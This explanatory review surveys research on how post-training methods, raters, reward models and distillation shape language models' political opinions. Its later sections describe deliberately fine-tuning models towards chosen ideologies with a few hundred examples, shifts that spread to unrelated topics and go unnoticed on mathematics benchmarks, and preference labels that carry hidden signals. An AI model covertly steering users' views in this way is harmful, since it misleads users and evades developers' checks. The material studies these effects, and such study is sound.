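They conclude that this stage caused little or no drift, which fits many of their results but not all. With UltraFeedback, support for action on climate change rose by 0.01 under DPO, 0.20 under PPO and 0.27 under SimPO. The last figure is about 70% of the shift that WildChat caused on immigration. PPO and SimPO moved the model from neutrality to support, while DPO moved it from neutrality to opposition. The data were the same, so the training method must have affected the direction.

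Bhatia and colleagues explain the generally small changes by the content of the pairs. In most of them, the preferred and rejected answers take nearly the same stance and differ in length, tone or style. The DPO loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, shows why such pairs carry little information about stance:

loss = −log σ( β × [ log( π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x) ) − log( π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x) ) ] )

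Here x is the prompt, y⁺ the preferred answer and y⁻ the rejected one. π is the probability that the model being trained gives an answer, and π₀ is the probability under a frozen copy of the starting model. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The constant β, which Bhatia and colleagues set to 0.1, controls how closely the model stays to the starting model. The loss falls when the preferred answer gains probability relative to the rejected one.

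The probability of an answer is the probability of its stance multiplied by the probability of its wording given that stance. If both answers support immigration, the stance term is the same for each and cancels in the subtraction, leaving only the wording terms.

Suppose the starting model supports immigration 60% of the time and opposes it 40% of the time, and training raises support to 80% without changing the wording within each stance. For a pair that prefers support to opposition, the term in square brackets grows from 0 to log(0.8/0.6) − log(0.2/0.4), or 0.98, and the loss falls from 0.693 to 0.645. For a pair in which both answers support immigration, the term is log(0.8/0.6) − log(0.8/0.6), or 0, so the change in stance leaves the loss at 0.693. Training on such pairs can still shift stance as a side effect, since the same parameters produce both stance and style.

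### Pairs that disagree

To widen the gap, Bhatia and colleagues had another model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, write a supporting and an opposing answer to each of 9,453 prompts. One version of the dataset always marked the supporting answer as preferred, and the other always marked the opposing answer. The table shows how far each version moved the WildChat-tuned Llama towards the preferred stance.

| Topic | PPO, support preferred | PPO, opposition preferred | DPO, support preferred | DPO, opposition preferred | SimPO, support preferred | SimPO, opposition preferred |
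|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | −0.01 | +0.01 | +0.84 | +0.90 | +0.43 | 0.00 |
| Immigration | 0.00 | +0.08 | +0.53 | +0.46 | +0.15 | +0.02 |
| Climate action | +0.05 | +0.04 | +0.44 | +0.57 | +0.24 | +0.02 |
| Death penalty | 0.00 | +0.14 | +0.30 | +0.81 | −0.01 | −0.01 |

DPO turned a mostly neutral model into a strong supporter or a strong opponent of abortion, depending only on which answers were labelled as preferred. Preference training can evidently change opinions, not just how the model answers, if the answers in each pair take different stances. Bhatia and colleagues say that DPO amplifies a stance the model already leans towards and only partly moves it towards other stances. The immigration figures fit that description slightly, but on the other three topics DPO moved the model further towards opposition than towards support.

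They attribute PPO's weak effect to its penalty for moving away from the starting model. However, PPO had a much larger effect after Alpaca, where it raised opposition to immigration by 0.37, compared with 0.26 for DPO. (The published tables give identical shifts for Llama and Qwen after Alpaca, so one set is probably a mistake.) PPO's effect may also be weak because it learns only from answers the model writes. A model that nearly always declines to take sides rarely produces an opposing answer for the reward model to score highly, whereas DPO trains on such answers directly.

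These experiments used small models and deliberately one-sided answers. However, Bhatia and colleagues cite a 2026 post by Engels and colleagues, *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties*, as a sign that SFT also matters most for safety behaviour in a commercial model.

### Mixing the opinions of two groups

Real tuning data contain answers from both sides, in unequal amounts. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, tested how these proportions affect a model. They used OpinionQA questions on which the most common answers of two groups fell on opposite sides of the scale. The comparisons were Democrats versus Republicans, people with more versus less education, and evangelical Protestants versus everyone else.

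The party comparison used 200 such questions. For training, 100 of them were reworded in 25 ways each, and the other 100 were held out. The training data had 11 versions with the same questions but different shares of Democratic answers, p, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1.

The researchers trained base versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 3 8B and OLMo 2 7B in five ways. One used only SFT, and the other four followed SFT with DPO, GRPO, or both in either order. In GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, the model answers a question several times and training favours the answers that score above the average for that question. The earlier stages used balanced data, so the measured lean came mainly from the last stage.

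The agreement score counts the questions on which the model's top answer matches the first group's most common answer (n₁) or the second group's (n₂):

agreement = n₁ / (n₁ + n₂)

amplification = agreement − p, if p is above 0.5
amplification = p − agreement, if p is below 0.5

When 60% of the SFT answers were Democratic, Llama's agreement score was 0.72, meaning it gave the Democratic answer to about 72 of the 100 questions covered in training and the Republican answer to the rest. The amplification was 0.72 − 0.60 = 0.12. When 40% of the SFT answers were Democratic, the agreement score was 0.26 and the amplification was 0.14 in favour of Republicans.

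The next table gives amplification in percentage points, averaged over the nine combinations of model and group comparison. The last column comes from a further experiment on undoing a lean.

| Training path | Questions covered in training, mean | Questions covered in training, range | Questions not covered, mean | Starting models, out of 11, that no final mixture could balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
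| SFT | 15.4 | 13.2 to 17.3 | −5.0 | none |
| SFT, then DPO | 16.5 | 13.6 to 18.0 | −6.6 | at most 2 |
| SFT, then GRPO | 8.9 | 1.1 to 15.2 | −7.7 | at most 2 |
| SFT, DPO, then GRPO | 4.4 | 0.2 to 8.4 | −10.3 | Llama 4, Qwen 5, OLMo 8 |
| SFT, GRPO, then DPO | 12.9 | −5.7 to 17.6 | −8.8 | Llama 3, Qwen 7, OLMo 0 |

SFT alone and SFT followed by DPO amplified the imbalance most, and the sequence ending in DPO and then GRPO amplified it least. Liu and colleagues suggest that DPO makes the model so confident in its answers that repeated attempts hardly differ, which leaves GRPO little to learn from. Training the models to write out their reasoning before answering largely removed the amplification, but the models still learned the lean.

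Part of the amplification arises because the score counts only the model's top answer. A model that matched the 60–40 split exactly by giving the Democratic answer a probability of 0.6 on every question would score 1.0, because that would always be its top answer. Liu and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with the full probabilities. Amplification fell on all five paths, most for SFT, but some remained. They warn that the ranking of the paths can depend on the score used.

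The models' answers to questions not covered in training still moved in the direction of the training data. The figures for these questions are negative because the answers moved by less than the imbalance in the data. A lean can therefore spread to questions that aren't in the tuning data, so post-training data could have shaped OLMo's views on Supreme Court cases even where Xu and colleagues found no relevant documents. But Liu and colleagues' unseen questions came from the same polls as the training questions and had the same format, so the spread may be weaker between less similar texts.

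### When balanced data undo a lean

Liu and colleagues also gave models a political lean and then tried to remove it. They started with 11 copies of Llama whose agreement with Democrats ranged from 0.00 to 0.99. A second round of SFT brought every copy to an even split when between 40% and 60% of the answers in the new data were Democratic. DPO on balanced data left the models near where they started, and the most one-sided copies reached an even split only when a clear majority of the answers came from the other side.

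The two loss functions account for this difference. Take a question with two answers, and let p be the share of training examples that favour the first. If training continues until the loss is as small as possible, the odds of the first answer become:

after SFT: p / (1 − p)
after DPO: starting odds × [p / (1 − p)]^(1/β)

With balanced data, p/(1 − p) is 1, so SFT gives even odds wherever the model started, while DPO multiplies the starting odds by 1 and leaves them unchanged. With β at 0.1, as in this experiment, bringing a model that favours one answer by 99 to 1 to even odds would take about 61% of preferences for the other answer. The same formula helps explain why DPO amplifies a majority opinion, since a 60–40 split multiplies the odds by 1.5 to the tenth power, or about 58. Actual training stops well before the odds shift that far, so the formula predicts the direction of the effect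 better than its size.

As the table shows, models on the paths with both DPO and GRPO were usually the hardest to correct. But Liu and colleagues used the one-sided mixture in every stage before the last, so these models had gone through two rounds of one-sided training instead of one. That extra round may matter more than the order of the methods.

A political lean from an early training stage can also persist after a later stage reverses the model's measured opinions. The researchers took models that SFT had made Republican and a second stage had made Democratic, and halved the parameter change from the second stage. On average, 59% of the answers that had matched Democrats switched to the Republican answer, compared with 1% in models that had been Democratic throughout. The contrast shows that two models with the same measured opinions can differ in how easily those opinions change, although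 undoing part of a stage should bring back some of the earlier opinions.

### Opinions passed on through non-political data

Developers often train a model on answers that another model wrote, a practice called distillation. Liu and colleagues tested whether distillation passes on opinions even if none of the answers concern opinions. They had pairs of Llama models with opposite leans answer 5,000 questions from each of three standard tests, on commonsense reasoning, general knowledge and school mathematics. They then trained smaller Llama, Qwen and OLMo models on those answers.

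The two teachers' students differed in the same direction as the teachers in every combination of training path, test, group comparison and student, even when the students learned from worked solutions to mathematics problems. The teachers had opposite and mostly strong leans, so an ordinary assistant's milder lean could have a much smaller effect.

If the effect does occur at that scale, a developer could not keep another model's opinions out by deleting the political examples. Studies that count political documents in tuning data, such as the one by Ceron and colleagues, would also miss part of the data's influence.

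### Assistant-style text in base models

All these experiments treat the base model as the state before post-training, but a released "base" model may already have learned from text written by AI assistants. People post chatbot answers online, so a recent web crawl will contain some. Developers also add such text on purpose, as the Allen Institute did for Olmo 3, and Bladon and Bent suspect that GLM 4's developers did the same.

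If a base model leans the same way as its tuned version, the lean may come from ordinary articles and forum posts, or from text that earlier assistants wrote after their own post-training. The second possibility complicates the argument that tuned models inherit their opinions from pretraining.

Older models mostly avoid the problem of learning from assistants' output. EleutherAI trained Pythia on the Pile, a corpus from 2020, two years before ChatGPT, so the left lean of that text predates today's assistants. But Pythia, the base model least likely to have learned from assistants, is also the hardest to measure because it gave many invalid answers.

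Liu and colleagues also had trouble with base models. All three chose the first option on at least 94.9% of the questions, so the researchers did not treat those answers as preferences.

### Reconciling the corpus and country studies

Ceron and colleagues found that Olmo 3's stances matched its training data before post-training began, while Bladon and Bent found that Qwen 2.5 favoured China only after post-training. These findings may not conflict, because the studies tested different model families, and one covers mostly domestic policy while the other covers conflicts between countries.

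The SFT experiments suggest how both could be right. If fine-tuning moves a model towards the stance of its tuning data, the size of the shift depends on how far those data differ from what the base model tends to say. Olmo 3's pretraining and SFT data both lean left, so fine-tuning changed little except the strength of the model's answers. Qwen's tuning data may have treated China quite differently from its pretraining text. Ceron and colleagues allow for such cases when they write that pretraining dominates unless alignment is intentional. They also found 1.7 to 2.7 times as much political content in pretraining corpora as in post-training data, but WildChat's rapid effect shows that a small amount of text can be enough to shift a model's opinions during fine-tuning.

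This explanation remains a guess for Qwen, because Alibaba has not released the data. Bladon and Bent blame "the humans" in their title, but their experiment cannot distinguish human raters from written guidelines or from answers that another model generated. Qwen's base model may also have had a preference that the letter-choice test failed to detect.

To decide between these possibilities, researchers could fine-tune the Qwen 2.5 base model on Olmo 3's public SFT data and repeat the conflict scenarios. If the model still strongly favoured China, the preference must already have been in the base model. If it were neutral, Alibaba's post-training would be the likely source.

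## What human raters and reward models contribute

Post-training could give a model an opinion in several ways. The most common explanation is that the model picks up the opinions of the people who rate answers for RLHF. If these raters prefer answers they agree with, a group of young graduates could produce an assistant that shares their opinions.

### The people who rated InstructGPT

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) describes the contractors who labelled data for OpenAI's InstructGPT. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through the freelancing site Upwork and the data-labelling company Scale AI. Of the 19 who answered a voluntary survey, about three quarters were under 35, and 17 had at least an undergraduate degree. The largest nationalities were Filipino and Bangladeshi (22% each), followed by American (17%).

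OpenAI chose the contractors partly for how often they agreed with its researchers about which texts were sensitive and which answers were better. Even so, two of them agreed on a comparison only about 73% of the time, and most comparisons had only one rater.

Other OpenAI projects used different people. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) describes its raters as more likely to be White and American, based on a survey of 21 of them. *WebGPT* (2021), about a model that answers questions using a web browser, drew on 56 contractors, most with degrees. Five of them supplied about half the data, so a survey that counts each rater once may misrepresent whose judgments the model learned from.

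Santurkar and colleagues noticed that OpenAI's tuned models matched groups similar to the InstructGPT raters, but did not conclude that the raters were the cause. They were right to be cautious. The published survey results on the raters do not cover politics, religion or income, so they cannot show that the raters were liberal or well-off. OpinionQA compares models with Americans, and only about three of the surveyed raters were American. Graduates in Manila and Boston may well disagree about guns or abortion. The model with the clearest lean, text-davinci-003, also came out some months after the InstructGPT paper, so its raters may have been different people.

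### Guidelines, prompts and borrowed answers

The raters' choices also reflected guidance from OpenAI's researchers, who wrote the raters' guidelines and answered questions about difficult cases in a shared chat room. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that they were therefore aligning the model with their own preferences as well as the raters'.

InstructGPT sometimes hedged on simple questions, such as what happens when someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed. Its developers suspect that their guidelines for raters contributed to this. They had told raters to reward answers that admit uncertainty, and the reward model may have learned to favour hedging in general, though they did not test this. If they are right, raters of any background who followed the same instruction could have produced a model that avoids taking sides on politics.

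Whether a rater's opinions can matter depends on the prompts. A rater's view of abortion makes no difference when the task is to rank summaries of an article about parrots. Most InstructGPT prompts came from customers trying out OpenAI's models on its website, and over 96% of the data was in English. For most of the project, customers joined from a waiting list that OpenAI had started with its own employees. Bhatia and colleagues found that even on contested subjects, the two answers in an ordinary preference pair usually take nearly the same stance.

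A model can also learn opinions from answers that another model wrote. The Alpaca data, which made a Llama model more supportive of immigration, came from text-davinci-003. A model trained on such answers may pick up opinions from the earlier model's raters, guidelines or pretraining text, even if its own developer hired no raters.

Preference labels may pass on opinions in a less obvious way. In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (2026), preference labels transmitted a liking for particular animals, such as cats or lions, to models trained on them with either SFT or DPO. A second round of SFT strengthened the effect, while a second round of DPO had a weaker effect. This shows that labels can carry more than a judgment of quality, but not that they can transmit views on issues such as immigration.

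### Reward models that lean left without political ratings

A reward model is closer to the ratings than the finished assistant is, so a lean that came from the raters should appear there. Fulay and colleagues tested three open reward models with ordinary preference training, from the OpenAssistant, RAFT and UltraRM projects. They used the political statements described earlier, which GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote in matched pairs of similar style and length. All three models scored the left-leaning statements higher on average. The gap was wider for larger models, though these also had different training data.

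The reward models trained only on true and false statements also mostly leaned left. Nobody had rated answers by preference for these datasets, so a reward model can lean left without learning from raters who favour left-wing answers.

The researchers also estimated the gap for each topic. In the table below, a positive number means that left-leaning statements scored higher. Each figure is the sum of the regression's main effect and its adjustment for the topic. The two columns use different reward scales, so only the signs and the order within each column are comparable.

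| Topic | Reward models trained on ordinary preferences | Reward models trained on true and false statements |
|---|---|---|
| Climate change | 1.37 | 0.07 |
| Animal rights | 1.36 | 0.01 |
| Labour unions | 0.67 | 0.23 |
| LGBTQ+ rights | 0.54 | 0.12 |
| Death penalty | 0.48 | −0.15 |
| Immigration | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| Taxation | −0.13 | −0.03 |

Both kinds of model preferred the right-leaning statements on taxation, but their results otherwise differed considerably. The gaps on climate change and animal rights were the widest under ordinary preference training and among the narrowest under training on facts. The two kinds of model leaned in opposite directions on the death penalty. These differences make it less likely that one cause explains both sets of results. Ordinary preference data may have added a lean of their own, but the underlying language models also differed, which could account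 for some of the contrast.

Fulay and colleagues found political content in only about 2% of one dataset and less than 1% of the others, and they removed it, so it is unlikely to have caused the lean after training on facts. The test itself may have contributed, along with the associations from pretraining discussed earlier. GPT-3.5, which wrote the test's statements, leans left on many tests and may have written the left-leaning statements more carefully or persuasively. Repeating the test with statements by real politicians would help rule this out.

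### Matching reward models with survey respondents

Survey questions give a different picture. Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, tested seven open reward models on 493 OpinionQA questions. The reward model scored each answer option as a reply to the question, and a softmax function turned the scores into an opinion distribution:

probability of an option = exp(its reward) / sum of exp(reward) over all options

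Elle then used the match score to compare these distributions with those of 60 groups of Americans. The reward models best matched people from the South with less formal education. They also matched people with incomes below $30,000 relatively well, and people with more extreme political views relatively badly. This pattern is almost the reverse of that of text-davinci-003, which matched liberals, graduates and high earners.

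It also seems to contradict the left lean that Fulay and colleagues found, although UltraRM and an OpenAssistant model appear in both studies. But the match score depends on how evenly a model spreads its answers, which for reward models depends on the scale of the rewards. Suppose four options get rewards of 2, 1, 0 and 0. The formula gives probabilities of 0.61, 0.22, 0.08 and 0.08. Tripling the rewards would change the probabilities to 0.95, 0.05, 0.00 and 0.00 without changing the order of the options.

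Reward models whose scores lie close together will give nearly even distributions. Elle's result may partly reflect the same artefact that made near-random base models seem to match people on low incomes. Fulay and colleagues compared only which of two statements scored higher, so their test does not have this problem.

Elle found that the seven models ranked the groups in similar orders, with an average rank correlation of 0.67. The correlation was 0.91 for income groups but only 0.42 for education groups, so the finding about education is less secure. The models could rank groups similarly because they share opinions, or because several of them give fairly even answers. Elle gathered most of the data in 2024. The study did not test how the reward models would affect an assistant trained with them.

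Telling a reward model to answer as a member of a particular group had only small effects, and most models matched the group better without the instruction.

### Values from the base model

Developers usually build a reward model from an existing language model, so it may have preferences before it is trained on any ratings. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) compared ten leading reward models built on Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. They asked questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had each reward model score every token in its vocabulary as the answer.

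The researchers then compared how the models ranked words for two concepts from psychology, "agency" (the pursuit of individual goals, with words such as "success" and "skills") and "communion" (relationships, with words such as "love" and "friends"). Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based ones did, and Gemma-based ones ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed when the question was about the worst thing ever. The differences were medium-sized. One developer had trained a Llama version and a Gemma version on the same preference data. The Llama version scored variations of "Freedom" highest, while the Gemma version gave its highest scores to variations of "Love".

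The language models that the reward models were built on showed the same split in the probabilities they gave to these words. The split already existed in the pretrained versions of Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B, before any instruction tuning.

To see whether ratings could remove the difference, Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models from Llama and Gemma on the same data. With about 77,000 preference pairs, the gap narrowed early in training but levelled off about a third of the way through. In further runs with different amounts of data, removing most of the gap took roughly 100,000 pairs or more. Even that amount did not close the gap between reward models built on Alibaba's Qwen and those built on Llama or Gemma. Another team's two reward models still differed after more than 630,000 pairs, but that team had used a method designed to preserve more of the original language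 model.

This matters because the assistant also starts from a base model. In the idealised mathematics of RLHF, training changes the odds between two answers as follows:

odds after training = starting odds × exp(reward gap / β)

The reward gap is the difference between the two answers' rewards, and β has the same function as in DPO. Suppose the base model favours one answer by 1.5 to 1, the reward model has inherited a preference for the same answer with a reward gap of 0.1, and β is 0.1. The odds then rise to about 4 to 1. Pretraining has affected the result twice, through the base model and through the reward model, even if no rater preferred that answer.

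However, the experiment tested single words, and its results do not clearly match either side of politics. When the researchers used words linked to moral foundations, Llama-based models ranked fairness and authority higher, while Gemma-based models ranked care, loyalty and sanctity higher. The values each family ranked higher therefore included some that moral foundations theory links to liberals and some that it links to conservatives. The study shows that reward models can inherit values from a base model, but it does not show that they inherit a left-wing lean.

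### Wider groups of raters

If raters' backgrounds matter, a more varied group should produce different data. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries, compared with about 40 raters for InstructGPT. The participants held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models and rated the answers on a sliding scale, without guidelines on what made an answer good. The researchers asked for some conversations about personal values or controversial subjects and left the topic of the others open.

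Each rating is linked to a profile of the rater, so researchers can compare the ratings of different groups. *PRISM-X* (2026), a follow-up on fitting models to individual users, uses the same dataset because few others are detailed enough. The British and American participants roughly match their countries' populations by age, sex and ethnicity, but the group as a whole is disproportionately White, Western and educated, and everyone took part in English. The listed background questions include religion and education but not party or ideology, so PRISM cannot directly show whether conservatives and liberals prefer different answers.

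Before the conversations, participants rated how important various qualities were in a language model. They largely agreed that factual accuracy, fluency and helpfulness were important, with average ratings of 86 to 89 out of 100. They were much more divided on whether a model should reflect their own values, which had an average rating of 54 and a standard deviation of 26. A developer who recruits a wider range of people will therefore still have to decide what to do when they disagree.

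Researchers can use PRISM to train a separate reward model for each country. *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (2026) describes how to test such models on GlobalOpinionQA, a collection of international survey questions. The reward model scores each answer option, and the researchers check whether its ranking matches how people in that country answered.

Researchers could test whether raters' nationality affects a model even without political content by training only on the conversations where participants could choose any topic, after removing the political ones. If a model trained on British ratings then matched British opinion better than a model trained on Mexican ratings did, the raters' nationality would have affected the model's opinions on subjects the raters had never been asked about.

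If the British and Mexican results differed, the prompts as well as the raters could be responsible, because participants chose their own topics, and Kirk and colleagues found some links between people's backgrounds and what they talked about. Finding no difference would also be weak evidence. By its published totals, PRISM yields at most about 67,000 pairs of rated answers, and a single country would yield far fewer. Christian and colleagues needed more than that to overcome the values their reward models had inherited.

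### What a model's opinions reveal about its raters

A model's opinions alone are not enough to identify its raters. Liberal raters could produce a left-leaning assistant, but so could conservative raters who followed guidelines that favoured left-leaning answers, or a developer who copied another assistant's output. Knowing who the raters were is also not enough to predict a model's opinions, because young, educated raters may have no effect on its politics if the prompts never raise a political question.

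If a model keeps a strong opinion after RLHF, and the training prompts covered the subject, then the ratings did not penalise that opinion enough to remove it. The raters may have shared the opinion, been indifferent to it, or judged the answers on their style.

To measure the raters' own influence, researchers would have to vary the raters, the guidelines and the base model separately. They could give the same pairs of political answers to liberal and conservative raters, with half of each group following a developer's guidelines and half using their own judgment. They could then train reward models from both Llama and Gemma on each of the four sets of ratings and compare how much each factor changes the result. If the liberal and conservative ratings differed only when people used their own judgment, a developer worried about political lean would do better to revise its guidelines than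 to replace its raters.

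## How cheaply a model's opinions can be moved on purpose

Raters, guidelines and borrowed answers can change a model's opinions without anyone intending it. Several researchers have deliberately fine-tuned models towards a chosen political position, which shows how firmly earlier training had fixed the models' opinions. A few hundred examples are often enough, and the effect spreads to subjects the examples don't cover. These experiments don't show that ordinary post-training produced the usual left lean.

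### RightWingGPT and the first controlled test

In early 2023, David Rozado, a researcher in New Zealand, gave ChatGPT 15 political orientation tests, and its answers scored as left-leaning on 14, according to the Manhattan Institute (2023), an American think tank. He then fine-tuned a "Davinci" model from OpenAI's GPT-3 family to give right-leaning answers. According to the description quoted in Marginal Revolution's *RightWingGPT* (2023), he wanted it to favour the traditional family, Christian values, low taxes and little regulation.

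According to a forum post on Fourmilab, Rozado trained the model on 5,282 pairs of prompts and answers, including rewordings by text-davinci-003, and spent less than $300 on computing. That figure excludes the cost of hosting the model for the public, which he could not afford. If he started from the base version of davinci, which expressed almost no opinions, he did not have to reverse an existing lean.

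In a more controlled test, Chen, He and colleagues (*How Susceptible are Large Language Models to Ideological Manipulation?*, 2024) had GPT-4 write about 1,000 questions on each of six topics (crime and guns, the economy, gender and sexuality, immigration, race, and science), with a left-leaning and a right-leaning answer to each question. They then fine-tuned Llama 2 7B and GPT-3.5 on one side's answers about one topic, leaving out questions that touched on the other five, and tested the models on all six. GPT-4 classified the models' answers by political leaning. The bias score, which ranges from −1 to 1, was the share of right-leaning answers minus the share of left-leaning ones.

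Both models moved in the intended direction on most topics, including those not covered in training. GPT-3.5 moved further than Llama 2. Some of its rightward shifts on the economy came close to 2, the largest possible, which means its answers went from nearly always left-leaning to nearly always right-leaning.

Chen and colleagues also tested how few examples were needed to shift a model's opinions. After only 100 left-leaning answers about gender, Llama 2's scores on the economy and race were close to −1, and its roughly neutral score on immigration fell to about −0.7. The same number of right-leaning answers moved the model well to the right on the economy and race but hardly at all on immigration.

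In another test, the researchers mixed 1,000 partisan answers with the 52,000 general examples of the Alpaca dataset. The partisan answers made up only about 2% of the data, but Llama 2's opinions still shifted substantially. The general examples therefore did little to dilute the effect, though the model was still trained on 1,000 partisan answers. Alpaca on its own also moved the model to the left.

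GPT-4 both wrote the training answers and classified the results, so the models might just have picked up phrases that GPT-4 classifies as partisan. Chen and colleagues checked this with the Political Compass Test, which uses questions written by people, and found shifts in the same directions. However, in their main test they asked the models for answers with a distinct political leaning. They allowed neutral answers, but the instruction probably made the scores more extreme than they would be in ordinary use.

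### Economics answers that change views on crime

Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, used much less obviously partisan training examples. They prepared a right-leaning, a left-leaning and a balanced answer to each of 200 economics questions, all in dry academic prose. On the best tax base, for instance, the right-leaning answer stresses that taxes on capital discourage investment, and the left-leaning one stresses that taxing wealth reduces inequality. The researchers fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4.1 on each set of answers.

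They then asked each copy about ten subjects outside economics. GPT-4.1 also acted as the judge and scored every answer from 0 (right) to 1 (left), with five answers per prompt. The shift on a subject is:

shift = average score after fine-tuning − average score before

"Breadth" is the range of subjects on which the shift differs significantly from zero. To see what fine-tuning adds, the researchers also put five of the training examples into a prompt for the original GPT-4.1 and told it to keep the same style, perspective and values on all topics. They call the difference "amplification":

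amplification = shift after fine-tuning − shift after prompting

| Subject | Fine-tuned on right-leaning answers | Right-leaning answers in the prompt | Fine-tuned on left-leaning answers | Left-leaning answers in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal justice | −0.31 | +0.11 | +0.18 | +0.19 |
| Non-Western politics | −0.23 | +0.02 | +0.21 | +0.13 |
| Environment and nature | −0.22 | −0.11 | +0.19 | +0.15 |
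| Science and technology | −0.21 | −0.04 | +0.20 | +0.14 |
| Moral foundations | −0.17 | 0.00 | +0.15 | +0.15 |
| History before 1900 | −0.22 | +0.01 | +0.22 | +0.12 |
| Health and medicine | −0.18 | +0.02 | +0.24 | +0.19 |
| Education | −0.25 | −0.04 | +0.21 | +0.17 |
| Personal relationships | −0.15 | −0.04 | +0.14 | +0.13 |
| Cultural taste | −0.11 | −0.04 | +0.21 | +0.15 |

Fine-tuning moved GPT-4.1's opinions by about a fifth of the scale in either direction, and the shift was significant on all ten subjects. Answers about everyday matters such as food and holidays also moved, but less. Answers to 46 control questions about hobbies, games and practical skills barely moved.

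Graham and colleagues conclude that prompting shows the direction of the effect and that fine-tuning pushes it further. Their results support this mainly for the right-leaning data. Left-leaning examples in the prompt produced more than three quarters of the shift that fine-tuning did, while right-leaning ones produced almost none outside economics. On economics questions, prompting shifted opinions nearly as far as fine-tuning did, in both directions. The prompt also held only five examples, while the fine-tuned models had learned from 200, so more examples in the prompt might narrow the gap.

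Two other tests did not use GPT-4.1 as a judge. On 159 questions with one left-wing and one right-wing option, the left-trained model chose the left-wing option 84% of the time, the balanced one 60% and the right-trained one 23%. On OpinionQA, the original GPT-4.1 matched Democrats slightly better than Republicans, by 0.047. Training on left-leaning answers widened this gap to about 0.07, and training on right-leaning ones cut it to 0.008. The right-trained model matched Democrats as well as before, but its match with Republicans rose from 0.662 to 0.703. So training on 200 economics answers removed most of the lean measured by this test, though the lean was small to begin with.

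### Extreme answers

The researchers also asked eight open questions of the form "What do you think about immigrants?", 20 times each. GPT-4.1 classed 28% of the right-trained model's answers as extreme, compared with 1% for the left-trained model and zero for the original and balanced models. Extreme answers included claims that gaps between racial groups are partly genetic. The right-trained model's rate varied a lot between questions, so its 95% interval runs from 7% to 48%.

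Results from a second set of 85 prompts, many of which push the model towards hard-right views, are harder to attribute to ideology. On a scale from 0 to 1, extremity rose from 0.14 in the original model to 0.40 in the right-trained one, but also to 0.29 in the balanced one. More than half of the increase therefore occurred without training on right-leaning answers. Fine-tuning of almost any kind can weaken a model's safety training, which may explain much of the increase.

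### Why the shift spreads

Graham and colleagues suggest that the model infers what kind of person would write the training answers and then answers other questions as that person would. Their experiments with music fit this idea. After training on 100 answers in the voice of a conservative, working-class country music fan, one model moved 0.30 to the right on criminal justice. Another model, trained on the opinions of a snobbish classical music lover, moved to the right on personal relationships but to the left on the environment, a mix of views that a certain kind of professor might hold.

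The style of the answers affects the shift as well as their content. When the researchers rewrote the economics answers in ChatGPT's usual tone but kept the substance, the average rightward shift fell from about 0.20 to 0.13. Some of the spread may be just word association. When asked to choose between turning left and turning right, the right-trained model chose right 49% of the time and the left-trained model 36%, compared with 44.5% before training.

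None of the 200 answers links capital taxes to prison sentences, so the model must have learned from earlier text, most likely in pretraining, that people's views on the two are correlated. The spread is therefore evidence that pretraining leaves political associations in a model, even though fine-tuning determines which of them appear in its answers.

Chen et al. and Graham et al. trained and tested their models in English, and the shifts they found may not carry over fully to other languages. For instance, Waight et al. found that further pretraining on Chinese state media had its largest effect in Chinese.

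### Replication, dilution and mathematics

Graham and colleagues repeated the experiment on Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google, and describe the results as smaller but in the same direction. Training on left-leaning answers moved Gemma's judged score by +0.087, and training on right-leaning answers moved it by −0.039. But balanced answers moved it further right, by −0.060, so the judged scores do not show that the right-leaning content caused the rightward shift. The forced-choice test gave a clearer result. Gemma chose the left-wing option 39% of the time before training, 46% after left-leaning answers, 32% after balanced ones and 21% after right-leaning ones.

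Mixing in an equal number of general examples, on topics such as programming, weakened GPT-4.1's rightward shift more than its leftward one. The left-trained model kept about half its shift and still differed significantly from the original on all ten subjects. The right-trained model's average shift fell to −0.02, and it differed significantly on only two. Graham and colleagues think the rightward shift was more fragile because GPT-4.1 leaned left at the start.

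Chen and colleagues found that partisan answers shifted a model's opinions when they made up 2% of the training data, which seems inconsistent with this result. But their data included 1,000 openly political answers and their model was smaller, while this study used 200 economics answers. The number of partisan examples and how openly they take sides may matter more than their share of the data.

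The partisan models did not become noticeably worse at mathematics. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, GPT-4.1 scored 94.6% before fine-tuning, 94.1% after fine-tuning on right-leaning answers and 94.5% after fine-tuning on left-leaning ones. A developer who checked only such scores would not notice that the model's politics had changed. GSM8K tests only mathematics, however, so other abilities may have been affected.

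Some of the training sets resembled what a company might use without any political aim. Training on 62 answers about business and finance moved GPT-4.1 by −0.14 or +0.13, depending on the answers' slant. Training on 50 answers about workplace policy that stressed diversity and systemic causes moved it by +0.15.

### Finer political targets

Moving a model to the left or right is easier than placing it at an exact position. In *Probing the Subtle Ideological Manipulation of Large Language Models*, Paschalides, Pallis and Dikaiakos (2025) tried to train models to express five distinct positions, from "progressive left" to "conservative right". They collected statements by 447 American politicians and sorted the politicians by which bills they had sponsored together. Then they fine-tuned Phi-2, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, first towards a broad political side and then towards a narrower position.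 They used about 2,100 to 6,800 question-and-answer pairs per position, plus other exercises.

On the Political Compass Test's 20-point economic scale, the progressive-left and centrist models were 7.38 points apart. When the researchers only told the original models which position to take, the gap was 2.44 points. But the progressive-left and left-wing models differed by only about one point, and the right-wing and conservative-right models by less than two, and neither difference was statistically significant.

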